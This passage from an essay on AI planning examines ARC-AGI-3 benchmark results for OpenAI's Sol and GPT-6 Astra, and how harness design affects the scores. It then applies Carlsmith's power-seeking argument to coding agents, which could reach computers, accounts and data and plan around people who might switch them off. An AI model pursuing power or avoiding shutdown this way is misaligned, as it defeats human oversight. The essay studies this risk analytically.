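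Besides memory, the Codex agent had the ability to write programs and keep files, a general description of how the games work, and an image of each grid. It could also take up to 1,500 actions on a level, whereas the official test stops a model at five times the human action count. The ARC Prize Foundation considers the effect of that limit negligible, since a level completed so slowly scores almost nothing. But a player has to complete each level to reach the next, and the later levels carry most of the score, so a higher limit could matter more than the foundation thinks. The games were also public before OpenAI released Sol, so its training data may be contaminated.

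Semi-private games reduce that last concern. Sol scored 7.8 per cent on them in the standard harness, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent. OpenAI's new result for Sol, 38.3 per cent, is not directly comparable with Opus 5's because OpenAI obtained it on the easier public games.

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported much higher scores for GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the semi-private games in the standard harness, which now carries forward only the notes a model selects. It scored 99.9 per cent in the Provider Adapter, a harness that preserves hidden reasoning and summarises long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared this 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, although the two figures came from different harnesses. The like-for-like increase is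 from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still a large improvement.

With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter, against 35.2 per cent in the standard harness. Since there was so little hidden reasoning to preserve, most of that gain probably came from having a fuller record of the game. In both cases, the harness supplied memory but no strategy for the games. The harness can count as part of the planner, since we wouldn't say a person is unable to plan just because someone wipes their memory every minute. The higher score is therefore the better measure of whether such a system can plan, and the lower one shows how badly the model copes without a reliable memory.

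Astra's notes contain short symbolic records of the game state and of sequences of moves it intended to make. In a third harness, where it could run code, Astra wrote a maze solver for one game, extended the solver to cover fights and moving patrols, and added a program to check its predictions against what happened. This is close to the procedure Rodionov prescribed in May. At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels, which is hard to explain by trial and error.

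Targeted training is a more serious alternative explanation. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that models learned its two earlier benchmarks from large numbers of similar puzzles, because Gemini 3's reasoning used the puzzles' colour code even though the prompt had not mentioned it. A developer could likewise train a model on many invented games. The private games were designed to differ from the public ones, so the model would not be remembering solutions, but it could learn a routine for exploring grid games that would be useless elsewhere. Astra's results contradict the foundation's view that such models need extensive knowledge of a field, at least in small, predictable worlds. They do not test the foundation's other condition, that models need exact feedback, because ARC-AGI-3 provides plenty of it.

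### Does the planning condition need breadth?

Carlsmith's planning condition does not require an agent to plan in more than one domain, so a coding agent could satisfy it, as AlphaGo does, even if it could do nothing useful outside a repository. His argument would apply to the agent only if it also met the other two conditions, advanced capability and strategic awareness.

The argument requires all three properties in a single system, so AlphaGo is not a power-seeking risk, however well it plans. The usual reply, that showing a narrow system plans proves little about risk, assumes that all narrow planners are like AlphaGo. Software agents differ because engineering and hacking are among the tasks that count towards advanced capability, so an agent that worked only with code could meet that condition without being good at anything else. A program can also reach many of the resources that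 would help a power-seeking system, such as computers, accounts and stored data.

The objection is strongest for strategic awareness. The ARC-AGI-3 games contain no institutions, money or people who might switch the player off, so success in them is not evidence about whether an agent would take such things into account when planning. An agent's ability to discuss them is not enough to show that it would, because the experiment with restarts showed that an agent can have a relevant fact available and still not act on it reliably.

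Breadth is also evidence about whether agents plan. On the pattern-completion account, coding agents succeed because they have learned the usual steps of a repair. That does not explain how a model can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game and then win in fewer moves than most people. The strongest systems can therefore probably plan when they have no routine to fall back on. But they may not plan when they repair code, because a model that has learned thousands of repairs may rarely need to do more than recall them, as the chess program does with its opening moves.

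Researchers could narrow the gap between games and repositories by removing software's advantages one at a time. In the calendar repository, they might penalize the agent for every command, allow a single run of the tests, make one of the edits irreversible, or replace the tests with a user who answers questions once a day. An agent that plans should respond by reading more, predicting more and keeping its few trials for the most important questions, while one that depends on the structure of the domain should keep working as usual and fail more often. Replacing the tests with a user would also come closest to conditions outside software, where a planner often learns only much later, and from other people, whether it has succeeded.
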